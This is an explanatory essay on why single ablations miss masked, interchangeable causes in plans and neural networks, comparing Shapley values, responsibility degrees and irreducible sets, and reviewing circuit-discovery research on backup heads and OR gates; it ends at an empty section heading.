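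Love and colleagues evaluate the method by changing one variable and, if the robot's behavior changes, checking whether the explanation includes that variable. In 1,800 comparisons on random trees, the method found the variable in all 687 cases where the behavior changed. They set aside the other 1,113 cases, where it did not change. Some of those variables may have been irrelevant, but any variable masked by a fallback would also be among them. The perfect score therefore shows that the method finds causes that pass the but-for test, but not how well it finds masked ones.

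They also tested a program with a 177-variable model, written for a robot that runs memory exercises. The largest search tried 545 changes, and no search took longer than 1.3 seconds. Since 545 changes form about 148,000 pairs, searching every pair at a similar speed would take several minutes, too long for a conversation with a user.

### Removing elements in sequence or at random

Removing elements one after another, without putting any back, takes only *n* runs for *n* elements and eventually blocks every alternative. But the loss measured for each element depends on the order of removal.

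| Order of removal | Loss assigned to K | Loss assigned to L | Loss assigned to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| K, then L and D in either order | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| L, K, D | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| L, D, K | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| D, K, L | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| D, L, K | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The losses in every row add up to 6, so any one row can look like a complete account. If we block the door first and keep it blocked, the lift gets credit for all 6 when we remove it next. If we remove the lift first and the door second, the door gets 5 of the 6. The card gets most or all of the credit if an entrance is still open when we remove it, and none otherwise.

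Random ablation avoids a fixed order by blocking a different random selection each time. *SPEX* (2025) uses this approach to find which parts of a language model's input matter jointly. It chooses which combinations to block, fits a simple formula to the results, and reads the important interactions off the formula. The same mathematics works for a planner's decisions.

With the card available, the value of the best plan is

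7.25 + 1.75*s* + 1.25*t* − 1.25*st*,

where *s* is 1 if the lift is available and −1 if it is blocked, and *t* is the same for the door. This way of writing the results is called a Fourier transform. The door has a coefficient of 1.25 although blocking it alone costs nothing. The reason is that a random selection blocks the lift half the time, and blocking the door then costs 5. The average cost is 2.5, which is twice the coefficient. Random ablation can thus reveal a masked element even before we look at interactions.

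To reduce the number of tests, SPEX chooses combinations whose results mix several coefficients, then separates the coefficients. Suppose we test the robot only with both entrances available and with both blocked, and get 9 and 3. Their average, 6, is the constant plus the joint coefficient (7.25 − 1.25), but we can't yet tell the two apart. Repeating both tests with the lift's setting reversed gives 8 and 9, and their average, 8.5, is the constant minus the joint coefficient. Subtracting the second average from the first and halving the result gives the joint coefficient, −1.25.

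Two entrances have only four combinations, so the method saves no runs here. When there are many elements but only a few large coefficients, most mixtures contain at most one large coefficient, and the reversed tests show which elements it involves. *ProxySPEX* (2025), a follow-up designed to need fewer model runs, reports that SPEX works with about 1,000 input features.

This approach works only when few coefficients are large, which is not true of an OR with many alternatives. If any one of ten entrances is enough and all are equally good, the formula has 1,024 coefficients. All except the constant are only about 0.006 in size, so a little noise would hide them. We could use the interaction terms from the previous section instead, since there is only one and its size is 6. *ProxySPEX* mentions a method that exploits this kind of simplicity. But a test that blocks each entrance with probability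 one half blocks all ten only once in 1,024 runs on average. Blocking each element 90 percent of the time would block all ten more often, but the card would usually be missing too, which brings back the restoration test's problem with ANDs.

### Policies that have never seen the blocked situation

A learned policy may fail on a blocked task that an optimal planner could solve, because the block can create a situation that never occurred in training. Suppose the delivery robot trained in a building where the lift always worked. If we block the lift, the robot may wait in front of it forever, even though the service door is open and its card would work there. The loss is then 10, the same as for deletion. The test shows what this policy would do, but it doesn't show that the building has no other route.

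This problem is worse for joint ablations. If each entrance was out of order in 5 percent of training runs, independently of the other, both were out of order in only 1 run in 400. The policy therefore has the least training on the test most likely to reveal the disjunctive dependency.

One precaution is to test only realistic changes. Urbaniak and colleagues recommend alternative values that the model could plausibly produce in the circumstances, and Love and colleagues suggest that a search could consider how probable each state is. But a strict limit could exclude the case where both entrances are closed, which provides the evidence we need.

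As a control, we can also close a room that the robot has no reason to enter and see whether its performance drops. If it does, unfamiliarity alone is causing part of the loss. Training with random closures makes the blocked situations familiar, but it also changes the policy we wanted to explain. Retraining a copy of the policy after each block would show whether another route exists, but it would require a training run for every test.

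## How should importance be shared among interchangeable routes?

One could object to searching for hidden alternatives on the grounds that a single ablation already measures a decision's full importance. On this view, if replacing the lift with the service door makes the plan worse by 1, then the lift matters by exactly 1, and any larger number is too high.

### Is a replaceable route worth only the difference?

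This objection has considerable merit. Suppose the lift needs a repair while the service door is working. The building's owner should pay at most 1 per delivery for the repair, because that is all the robot loses without the lift. An explanation that put the lift's importance at 6 would lead the owner to overpay. Baseball statisticians reason the same way. Their Wins Above Replacement measure counts how many wins a player contributes compared with a possible replacement (Wu and Gerstenberg, 2024, *If not me, then who?*). Anyone who wants to know how much the two entrances matter together can block both and get a loss of 6. On this view, the loss of 0 for the door is also correct, because the robot loses nothing without it.

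The reply is that "what is lost without the lift alone?" and "what is the card for?" are different questions. The answer to the first is 1, but the answer to the second is a description rather than a number: the card gets the robot into the office by the lift or the service door. Someone who asks what the card is for may want to predict when the robot will take it, or to decide whether the building still needs cards, and single losses of 1 and 0 don't help with either.

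They also mislead anyone who adds them up. An owner who closes both the lift and the door, because closing the lift alone loses 1 and closing the door alone loses nothing, expects to lose 1 but loses 6. People sometimes excuse their behavior in a similar way, by saying that someone else would do it if they didn't. Wu and Gerstenberg describe a 2013 experiment by Falk and Szech in which more participants were willing to have a mouse killed for a fixed sum when they traded in a market than when they decided individually. Each trader can argue that another would have made the same trade, but if we accept that argument from all of them, nobody is responsible for the mouse's death.

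The single loss is therefore the right measure for a decision about one element when everything else stays available, but not for explaining why the robot wants the card or for dividing the joint loss of 6 between the two entrances.

### Sharing the joint loss

When we remove elements in sequence, the loss assigned to each one depends on the order. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages these losses over all possible orders. The lift's loss is 1 if we block it first and 6 if we block it second, and the door's is 0 or 5:

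- Lift: (1 + 6) / 2 = 3.5
- Service door: (5 + 0) / 2 = 2.5

We can get the same figures from the interaction terms, because the Shapley value splits each term equally among its members. The lift gets its own term of 1 plus half of the joint term of 5, and the door gets only the other half.

This shortcut is useful when the building also has a freight hoist. The non-zero terms are then 1 for the lift alone, 1 for the lift and door together, and 4 for all three entrances:

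- Lift: 1 + 1/2 + 4/3 ≈ 2.83
- Service door: 1/2 + 4/3 ≈ 1.83
- Hoist: 4/3 ≈ 1.33

The shares add up to 6 in both buildings. With an optimal planner, blocking one more action never improves the result, so no order produces a negative loss that could cancel out a positive one. An action's share is therefore zero only if blocking it makes no difference in any combination. Masked actions such as the door and the hoist get positive shares, even though blocking either one alone causes no loss.

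But a share is a poor guide to decisions about a single entrance. An owner who paid 3 to keep the lift running because its share is 3.5 would avoid a loss of only 1. Shares are better suited to splitting a bill, for example if two contractors maintain the entrances and the owner wants to pay each in proportion to their share of what they jointly provide.

The shares also depend on which routes we include and how we divide them. Adding the hoist lowered the lift's share from 3.5 to 2.83, although the lift was unchanged and removing it still reduced the plan's value by 1. Suppose instead that there is no hoist, and the service entrance has two door panels, either of which is wide enough for the robot. If we list the panels separately, the lift's share falls from 3.5 to 2.67, even though the building is the same. Each panel gets 1.67, for a combined share of 3.33, compared with 2.5 when we counted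 them as one door.

Adding the card to the list changes the shares again. Averaging over the six orders in which we can block the card, the lift and the door gives 3.83 to the card, 1.33 to the lift and 0.83 to the door. The robot loses the full 6 without the card, but the card's share is smaller because in some orders we block one or both entrances before the card.

### What the average conceals

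Different dependencies can produce the same shares, which is a more serious problem for explanation. The table compares three cases in which two elements are together worth 6.

| How the elements combine | Loss without one | Loss without both | Shapley values | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough (OR) | 0 | 6 | 3 and 3 | 6 |
| Each adds 3 (a plain sum) | 3 | 6 | 3 and 3 | 0 |
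| Both are necessary (AND) | 6 | 6 | 3 and 3 | −6 |

A user who sees only "3 and 3" can't tell whether the robot has two ways into one office or two separate deliveries to make.

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) show the same thing with real loan data in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*. They trained a model on loans from the lending platform Lending Club and simulated a bank that refuses any applicant whose estimated probability of default is above 23 percent. They explained the refusals with SHAP, a popular program that estimates Shapley values by sampling orders. For one applicant, they considered only loan size and income. Improving either would have been enough to get the loan, and SHAP gave each a weight of 0.5. They then supposed that the bank lowered its limit by 2.5 percentage points, so that the applicant had to improve both, and the weights were still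 0.5 each. Under the stricter rule, either problem is enough for a refusal, so changing one at a time makes both look irrelevant. This masking doesn't occur under the original rule, so the weights can't be used to tell whether masking is present.

Interaction indices are designed to recover this information. The Shapley interaction index for a pair measures how the two elements interact when the others are available and when they are blocked, then averages the results. In the building with the hoist, the interaction between the lift and the door is 1 if the hoist is available and 5 if it is blocked, so their index is 3. The interaction between the lift and the hoist is 0 if the door is available and 4 if it is blocked, so their index is 2. This index shows that the lift and the hoist can replace each other. Their ordinary interaction term was zero because the door masked this.

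However, the index is an average, so it can also hide interactions that cancel out. Suppose moving a crate takes two of three robots and is worth 6. For any pair, if the third robot is working, the two are substitutes and their interaction is 6. If the third is out of order, both are necessary and their interaction is −6. These average to zero, so the index is the same as for robots that work on unrelated jobs.

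An element can get a Shapley value of zero even when removing it alone changes the result. Fernández-Loría and colleagues construct a decision rule with three inputs where changing any one of them reverses the decision, but the inputs' Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The third input helps in some orders and hurts in others, so its effects cancel out. This can't happen when an optimal planner replans after each block, but it can happen with deletion. In the plan that fills a cup twice, deleting either the emptying or the second filling breaks the plan, and then deleting the other repairs it. Averaged over the two orders, each step gets zero. This correctly suggests that the pair is useless, but it could mislead someone into skipping only one of the steps, which would break the plan.

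### Degrees of responsibility

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2004) build on the Halpern-Pearl definitions of causation to propose a score based on a minimum rather than an average. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of changes needed to make the outcome depend on that cause alone.

In their election example, if a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, we have to switch five other votes before any one supporter's vote decides the result, so each supporter has a responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, every supporter's vote already decides the result, so each has a responsibility of 1.

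The robot's choice to take the card doesn't depend on the lift while the door is working, but it does once we close the door. That is one change, so the lift's responsibility for the choice is 1/2, and by the same argument so is the door's. If there is also a hoist, we have to close two entrances before the choice depends on the third, so each has a responsibility of 1/3. For the delivery itself, the lift has a responsibility of 1, because we only have to hold fixed that the robot doesn't use the door, which is already true and so doesn't count as a change. The door has a responsibility of 0 because it isn't a cause of the delivery.

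Similarly, Halpern's *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives Suzy and Billy 1/2 each if their rocks hit the bottle together.

When an outcome has an OR structure like this one, the degree of responsibility can equal a Shapley value calculated on the yes-or-no choice instead of the reward. The two differ for an AND structure. If the robot needs both the card and the lift to enter the office, each has a responsibility of 1 but a Shapley value of 1/2. Degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to 1, so they can distinguish two necessary elements from two interchangeable ones.

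They are also useful to anyone who runs ablations. If making further options available never makes the result worse, *N* + 1 is the size of the smallest minimal blocking set that contains the element. A responsibility of 1/3 means that a test has to block at least three elements, including this one, to show what this element does. In the building where a guard or a code can open the gate behind the service door, the card's responsibility for getting into the office is 1, the lift and the door have 1/2 each, and the guard and the code have 1/3 each.

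The score doesn't measure the size of each reward. The lift and the door each get 1/2 for the choice of the card, although the lift is worth 1 more than the door. The door would still get 1/2 if its reward fell from 9 to 5, because that would still justify taking the card. If the reward fell below 4, it would no longer justify taking the card, and the door's responsibility would drop to 0.

Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is the responsibility someone would expect given what they know. Suppose the lift always works but the door works on only 80 percent of days, and the user doesn't know whether the door worked that day. The lift's expected responsibility for the choice is 0.8 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, and the door's is 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.4. This is a reasonable way to give an unreliable backup less weight.

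### Naming sets instead of scoring elements

Fernández-Loría and colleagues argue that a single number per element can't explain a decision, because each element's effect depends on the others. They want an explanation to name irreducible sets of inputs, which are equivalent to minimal blocking sets. Changing every input in such a set changes the decision, but changing only some of them doesn't.

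In the loan example, the original rule produces the sets {loan amount} and {income}. The stricter rule produces the single set {loan amount, income}, although the weights stayed the same.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues search for the sets by starting with the inputs that move the model's score the most. They add inputs until the decision changes, then check whether a smaller set would have been enough. The table shows the results for two refused applicants whose most important features, according to SHAP, were the same.

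| | Applicant 1 | Applicant 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible sets | 6 | 15 |
| Set that both share | Loan amount | Loan amount |
| Example of another set | Income and length of credit history | Income |

The two applicants have only one explanation in common. Applicant 4 could get the loan with an average income and no other change, but applicant 1 would also have to improve something else. The applicants couldn't learn this from weights that rank the same features highest for both of them.

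Fifteen explanations are a lot for one person to read. Fernández-Loría and colleagues suggest attaching a penalty to each change, so that the search finds the most relevant sets first. For example, telling a man that he would not have received a heart-attack warning if he were female doesn't help him reduce his risk. If we give a change of sex an infinite penalty, the search looks for changes he can make instead. For the delivery robot, a building manager might want to see sets of doors and lifts, while an engineer might be more interested in faults in the robot.

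The sets also depend on what replaces the original value. The results above come from replacing each feature with its average for all applicants. When Fernández-Loría and colleagues instead used the value they would expect for an approved applicant with similar characteristics, applicant 4 had one explanation, a low income, instead of fifteen. The loan amount no longer appeared because similar people had asked for similar amounts. For a plan, we similarly have to decide whether an ablation closes the lift or makes it as slow as an average lift. If the lift is only slower, the robot may still use it, and ablating the set {lift, door} may no longer change anything.

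A set shows how its members are related but not how much value depends on them. {Lift, door} would be the same set if getting into the office were worth 600 instead of 6. Adding the joint loss and the single losses to the explanation solves this without averaging.

### How people credit replaceable contributions

Psychologists have studied how people judge responsibility when several contributors could have produced the same outcome. These judgments matter for explanation because people are likely to think a cause explains an outcome better if they consider it more responsible for that outcome (Miller, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, 2017).

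In an earlier experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado, teams of four had to count the triangles in a complex figure under time pressure. In one condition, a team won if at least one player got the right answer. Participants gave a successful player less credit when more teammates also succeeded, as the degree of responsibility predicts.

In *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) asked 40 people to judge players in a fictional game show. Each player had to click on a moving dot a certain number of times. Some teams needed every player to succeed, some needed only one, and others had mixed rules. Participants rated how critical player A was before the game, then how responsible player A was for the result.

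When the rules stayed the same, player A's mean responsibility rating was 82 or 90 out of 100 if A's result already made a difference, 58 if one other player's result would have had to change before it did, and 48 if two would have had to change. A strict but-for test would have given zero in the last two cases, but people still hold replaceable contributors partly responsible.

They don't simply follow Chockler and Halpern's formula either. In two situations where it gave player A 1/2, the mean ratings were 66 and 25, with the higher rating where A had seemed more critical beforehand. Across all the situations, the formula's correlation with the ratings was 0.77, and adding a measure of how critical A was raised it to 0.90. But the combined model still reached 0.89 when the but-for test replaced the formula, so the overall fit is weak evidence for the formula. The ratings of 48 and 58 are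 better evidence, because the but-for test gives the same score to all players who wouldn't have changed the result.

Credit and blame depend on the structure of the task as well as on how many people share them. In *Finding fault*, Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) studied how people blame the members of a losing team. Participants blamed a player more when the teammate who succeeded was also needed for the team to win than when that teammate could have replaced the player. The same number of players failed in both cases, so participants were not just dividing a fixed amount of blame among them.

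Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Zultan (2023), in *Making a positive difference*, tested a task with the same structure as the key card and the two entrances. Player A had to succeed, and so did at least one of players B and C. Of the models they compared for predicting how critical people would consider each player before the game, the one that did best overall scores a player by how likely they are to have made the difference if the team wins. If each player succeeds half the time, the team can win in three equally likely ways: all three succeed, only A and B do, or only A and C do. A makes the difference in all three, and B and C in one each, so the card would score 1 and each entrance 1/3.

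In another task, the team won if A succeeded or if B and C both did. A rule that divides importance equally between the two routes predicts the same rating for A and B. The 40 participants rated A as more critical, which makes sense because B can help only if C succeeds too. In a later experiment, where players differed in ability, the model based on whether a player makes the difference in a win was the best fit for 50 participants. No other model was the best fit for more than nine.

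In these studies, every contributor had at least attempted the task, whereas the robot never used the service door. Wu and Gerstenberg's experiments are closer to this case. Participants read about a ship that needed one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor. One of each had helped to build it, and the village had up to four others in each trade who could have done the work instead. Each of the three experiments had 100 participants, half of whom judged craftspeople and half gears in a machine.

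Participants assigned less responsibility to contributors who had more potential replacements. Most of the drop came with the first replacement. In the second experiment, the replacements also differed in how likely they were to be available. A craftsperson with four replacements who were probably free got a mean responsibility rating of 63, compared with 70 when all four were probably busy.

These differences are small. In the model fitted to the first experiment's ratings of craftspeople, a contributor with no possible replacement gets a rating of about 88 out of 100. If a replacement would certainly have stepped in, the rating falls to about 60. A single ablation would put the replaceable contributor's importance at zero. For gears, the ratings are about 86 and 44.

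Participants also disagreed among themselves. A model that ignores replacements and credits every contributor equally best fit the judgments of 18 of the 50 participants who judged craftspeople and 13 of the 50 who judged gears. One participant said that the ship needed all three trades, so they deserved equal credit "regardless of how many people were available".

The experiments therefore support part of the objection from replaceability. Most people think a contribution matters less if something else could have replaced it. But they don't reduce its importance to the difference between it and its replacement, and a sizeable minority don't reduce it at all. The participants were rating responsibility, not choosing between explanations of a plan, so the results don't show which wording would help a user most. They suggest, though, that many users will misread a score of zero as meaning that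 the element did nothing.

### What to tell the user about the card

The table shows what each approach would tell someone who asks why the robot took card K.

| Approach | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Blocking each entrance alone | "Without the lift, the robot would lose 1. Without the service door, it would lose nothing." |
| Blocking the card alone | "Without K, the robot would lose 6." |
| Shapley value | "Getting into the office is worth 6 more than reception. The lift accounts for 3.5 of this and the service door for 2.5." |
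| Interaction index | "The lift and the service door can largely replace each other." |
| Degree of responsibility | "The lift and the service door are each half responsible for the choice of K." |
| Irreducible set | "K is needed because it opens the lift or the service door. The robot would leave it behind only if both were closed." |

Only the last explanation lets the user predict what the robot will do when an entrance closes. We can add the amounts in one more sentence: "The lift is worth 1 more than the door, and losing both would lower the plan's value by 6." If a second card, K2, does the same job, "K is needed" is no longer true, and the explanation should begin, "The robot needs K or K2, because either card opens the lift and the service door."

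## Does masking occur inside neural networks?

Researchers can switch off any part of a neural network and measure how its output changes, so ablation is a standard way to study them. They have known since at least 2022 that another part sometimes takes over from the one they switched off. It is less clear how common this is, and how often it completely hides a part's role.

### Circuits, noising and denoising

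Most of this research concerns transformers, the type of network used in current language models. A transformer processes text in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between word positions, and usually an MLP, which transforms the information at each position separately. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total that later layers take as input. At the end, the network gives each possible next word a score, called a logit.

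A circuit is a subgraph of the network that carries out a particular task. Its nodes are components such as heads and MLPs, and its edges are the connections between them. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers usually find one. They choose a task and a measure of success, decide how finely to divide the network, and then remove every part that the task can do without. The paper automates the last step with a program called ACDC. One test used GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model from 2019, which can complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. For this task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges.

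Setting a component's output to zero can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, so researchers often replace it with the same component's output on a different prompt. For example, the clean prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the expected next word is "Mary". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Alice", so "Mary" is no longer the obvious answer.

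Noising runs the model on the clean prompt but replaces one component's output with its output from the corrupted prompt. If the answer gets worse, the component mattered. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt but gives one component its output from the clean prompt, to see whether this restores the answer. Denoising is equivalent to a restoration test on a plan.

### Heads that take over

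In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to complete the sentence about Mary and John. On this task, called indirect object identification, the model prefers the right name in 99.3 percent of examples. The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and three "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

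When Wang and colleagues knocked out the name movers, other heads began to copy the name. These backup heads don't normally copy it, so an ablation that leaves the name movers in place won't reveal the backup heads' role. The service door in the key-card example is the same kind of backup, because the robot uses it only when the lift is closed.

The researchers found the name movers despite the backups by using path patching. This method corrupts a head's output only on its direct path to the logits and keeps all other heads at their original outputs, so the backups cannot respond. Similarly, holding fixed that the robot does not use the service door shows that the lift caused the delivery. An ordinary knockout lets later heads respond, as blocking a route lets a planner replan. But the later heads produce different outputs because they receive different inputs, not because the network searches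 for a new plan.

Wang and colleagues found another possible case in the MLPs. The model still did the task well when they knocked out any one MLP except the first, but it failed when they knocked out the other 11 together. This could be masking, or it could be 11 small drops in performance adding up. To tell which, we would have to compare the joint drop with the sum of the single drops.

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues called self-repair in language models the hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads to replace the ones it lost.

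### Finding one input of an OR, or neither

Automated searches have a related problem, which Conmy and colleagues demonstrated on a tiny transformer that computes an OR. Two heads each output 1, and an MLP computes 1 − ReLU(1 − *x* − *y*), where *x* and *y* are the heads' outputs and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The result is 1 if either head is on and 0 if both are off.

ACDC found only one of the two heads. It removes edges one at a time and leaves out any edge whose removal makes little difference. Removing the first head changes nothing, so ACDC leaves it out. Removing the second then lowers the result from 1 to 0, so ACDC keeps it. Which head it keeps depends only on the order of the search.

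A second method, subnetwork probing, also found one head, along with several unnecessary parts. It learns which components to keep by balancing accuracy against circuit size, and a second input to an OR adds size without improving accuracy.

The third method, which ranks heads by an importance score, found neither head. It relies on gradients, which measure how much the network's output would change if a head's output changed slightly. With both heads on, a slight change in either has no effect, so both score zero.

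Conmy and colleagues say that this toy case has many easy fixes, but that it is less clear which improvements would help most with real language models.

### Preemption and effects that do not carry through

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) connects these results to the philosophy of causation. Backup heads and the hydra effect are cases of preemption, because the backup contributes only when the first component is missing. Overdetermination would occur if two neurons each raised a third neuron's activation almost to its maximum, so that removing one hardly lowered that activation.

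Mueller considers preemption easier to discover, because researchers can ablate the components they have already found and see what replaces them. But they first have to find the component that normally produces the behavior. If a backup component compensates fully, ordinary ablation misses both components. It finds the first only if the backup compensates imperfectly, or if the test holds the backup fixed, as path patching does.

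Partial masking can be enough to exclude a component, because researchers usually leave out everything whose effect falls below a chosen cutoff. Still, Mueller notes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in large language models. Researchers often find redundancy in networks and can remove many parts without much loss. But when several components have the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so removing any one makes a measurable difference.

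An ablation can also have no effect for a reason unrelated to backups. Suppose a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Dependence is therefore not always transitive. Similarly, a component in a network can affect an intermediate result that matters for the output without noticeably affecting the output.

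Mueller gives an example from Pythia 70M, a small language model. An earlier study had found a circuit for continuing numbered lists. It included a feature (an interpretable pattern of activity) that promotes the next item in a sequence, but did not show what produced this feature. Mueller measured effects on the feature instead of on the model's output and found a chain of earlier features. Some detect individual numbers, later ones detect lists of numbers, and still later ones detect increasing sequences.

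### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, combine noising and denoising to find the alternatives that each method misses on its own. They divide a circuit into AND, OR and ADDER gates, according to how each component responds to its inputs. An ADDER gate sums the contributions of its inputs.

The demonstration uses a tiny transformer with two heads, A₁ and A₂. Each outputs 1, except that A₂ outputs 1.5 in the ADDER gate. Their sum, *x*, goes into one of three formulas.

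| Gate | Formula | Both on | Only A₁ on | Only A₂ on | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(*x* − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | ReLU(*x*) | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

Noising starts with both heads on and corrupts one, which changes the result for AND and ADDER gates but not for OR gates. Denoising starts with both heads off and restores one, which changes the result for OR and ADDER gates but not for AND gates. For the gate where changing one head has no effect, a search that removes edges one at a time, like ACDC, still finds one of the two inputs, while a gradient-based search finds neither.

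To separate the gates, Chen and colleagues build one circuit by noising and another by denoising, then compare them:

- Edges only in the noising circuit belong to AND gates.
- Edges only in the denoising circuit belong to OR gates.
- Edges in both belong to ADDER gates.

This takes two searches instead of one, but far less computation than testing every combination of edges. The reasoning relies on each gate connecting directly to the output, and it can fail when gates are nested. In the key-card example, blocking the lift alone changes little, and restoring it alone gains nothing while the card is still blocked. Both tests can therefore miss an input to an OR gate that feeds an AND gate.

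Chen and colleagues checked their classification on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small. They removed either one or two edges leading to the same component, repeated this 30 times for each component, and measured how far the model's output probabilities shifted. For AND gates, removing two edges had about the same effect as removing one. For ADDER gates, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one. For OR gates, removing one edge had little effect.

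The last result is weak evidence for an OR gate, because noising had already missed those edges, so a small effect was expected. A large effect from removing all the gate's inputs together would be stronger evidence. Removing two edges tests this only if the gate has exactly two inputs.

Comparing Chen and colleagues' gates with the component roles that Wang and colleagues had identified provides further support. The inputs to an OR gate almost always had the same function. For example, several heads that detect the repeated name feed one head that suppresses it. AND gates usually combine different functions. The three name movers feed the output through an ADDER gate, so each makes its own contribution, as Mueller would expect.

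### Why a circuit can pass the usual test and still be incomplete

A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's output when everything outside it is corrupted. It is complete if it includes all the important paths, which researchers can test by removing the circuit and checking that the model fails. A circuit can be faithful with only one input to each OR gate but needs all of them to be complete, so testing for faithfulness doesn't reveal missing alternatives.

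Chen and colleagues compared circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges on the indirect-object task, year completion and a grammatical agreement task. They found the circuits using ACDC, EAP (which is gradient-based) and EdgePruning (which learns which edges to keep). On average, circuits found by combining noising and denoising were about as faithful as those found by noising alone, and both were more faithful than those found by denoising alone. EAP was an exception, because its noising circuits were clearly less faithful than its combined ones, and with noising alone it finds no OR inputs.

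The combined method did better on completeness. Removing the circuits it found damaged the model more than removing circuits of the same size found by noising, and the difference was largest for EAP.

Missing alternatives also make a circuit less reproducible. Chen and colleagues built 30 circuits from different random starting points and counted the edges on which each pair differed. For circuits of 1,000 edges on the indirect-object task, noising circuits differed by more edges than combined ones did, on average by about 22 with ACDC, 90 with EdgePruning and 5 with EAP. This fits the OR-gate explanation, because ACDC and EdgePruning keep an arbitrary input of each OR gate, while EAP consistently keeps none. Two researchers could therefore publish different circuits for the same model and task, both of them faithful.

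Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their contribution is mainly theoretical, because the combined circuits were not significantly more faithful than existing ones. The gain in completeness matters more for finding out which components could take over.

### How common are OR gates?

The measured proportions of AND, OR and ADDER edges depend heavily on the search method. ACDC finds nearly equal numbers of each. EAP and EdgePruning find far fewer OR edges, and EdgePruning also finds few AND edges. Chen and colleagues attribute these differences to ACDC keeping every edge whose effect exceeds a cutoff, while the other two methods favor edges with large individual effects. ADDER gates contribute the most to the output under all three methods.

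The method can also mislabel edges when the two circuits differ in size. Suppose five edges belong to ADDER gates and have effects of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 in both tests. If the noising circuit includes all five but the denoising circuit is limited to the strongest three, the two weakest edges appear only in the noising circuit, and the method labels them AND. If the sizes are reversed, the method labels them OR. Chen and colleagues call this problem misalignment.

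To measure it, they compared a noising circuit of 100 edges with denoising circuits of 60 to 140 edges. Denoising circuits that were much too small led to many false AND edges, and much too large ones led to many false OR edges. The errors fell to a level they consider acceptable when the circuits were about equal in size, so they use equal sizes throughout.

This rule makes the proportions harder to interpret. If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 60, 40 edges appear only in the first and 40 only in the second. The comparison will therefore give 40 AND edges and 40 OR edges whatever the network is like, so the nearly equal numbers of AND and OR edges from ACDC may come partly from the method. The results suggest that GPT-2 Small contains OR gates, but they don't measure how common these are.

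### A result that points the other way

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, studies Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in about 100 million cells. Its features correspond to patterns of gene activity, and many of them match known biological processes. The study ablates features singly, in pairs and in groups of three, and measures the effects on features in a later layer. It then calculates a ratio:

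ratio = joint effect / sum of the single effects

A companion study found a median ratio of 0.74 for 20 pairs of features. The new study found an average of 0.59 for seven groups of three features from the same biological pathway, and 0.56 for an eighth group that combined two pathways. Kendiukhov concludes that redundancy increases as more features are involved.

An OR gate would produce the opposite. As with plans, alternatives that mask each other have a joint effect larger than the sum of their single effects, so the ratio is above 1. The ratio is 6/1 = 6 for the lift and the service door, and 6/12 = 0.5 for the card and the lift in a building with no other entrance. The table compares Geneformer with three simple structures in which the tested elements are the gate's only inputs.

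| How the elements combine | Ratio for two | Ratio for three |
|---|---|---|
| Any one is enough (OR), with slightly different values | Far above 1 | Far above 1 |
| Contributions add up (ADDER) | 1 | 1 |
| All are necessary (AND) | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Geneformer | 0.74 | 0.59 |

Geneformer's ratios lie between those for ADDER and AND. The fall from 0.74 to 0.59 also fits overlapping effects, since the ratio for an AND falls in the same way. The formula in the study's methods section puts the joint effect in the numerator, but one sentence in the study describes the ratio the other way round, as the share of the joint effect that the single effects would predict, which would make 0.59 a sign of masking. The other results agree with the formula. Of 5,000 measured joint effects on later features, 4,703 were smaller than the sum of the single effects, 290 were about equal to it and seven were larger.

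Kendiukhov also infers that the model contains no AND gates, which would require several of these features at once, but the ratios don't support this. If a later feature needed all three, removing any one would have the same effect as removing all of them, and the ratio would be about 0.33. Values below 1 are therefore compatible with some AND gates.

Each group contains one feature from the first layer and two from later layers, so another possible explanation is that the earlier features feed the later ones. Ablating the first-layer feature would then remove much of what the other two pass on. This would also explain why ablating a third feature usually added almost nothing once the first two were gone. If the three had been alternatives, ablating the last one should have had the largest effect.

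These results show overlapping effects, which can reasonably be called "redundancy", but they are not evidence of hidden backups. If anything, they suggest that backups were rare among the features tested, although eight groups are a small sample. Elsewhere in the study, Kendiukhov ablated 4,065 features from one layer, one at a time, and only eight had no sizeable effect on any of the later features measured. Complete masking therefore seems uncommon in that layer, though a backup can still hide some of a feature's effects when others are visible.

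### Removing a circuit and searching again

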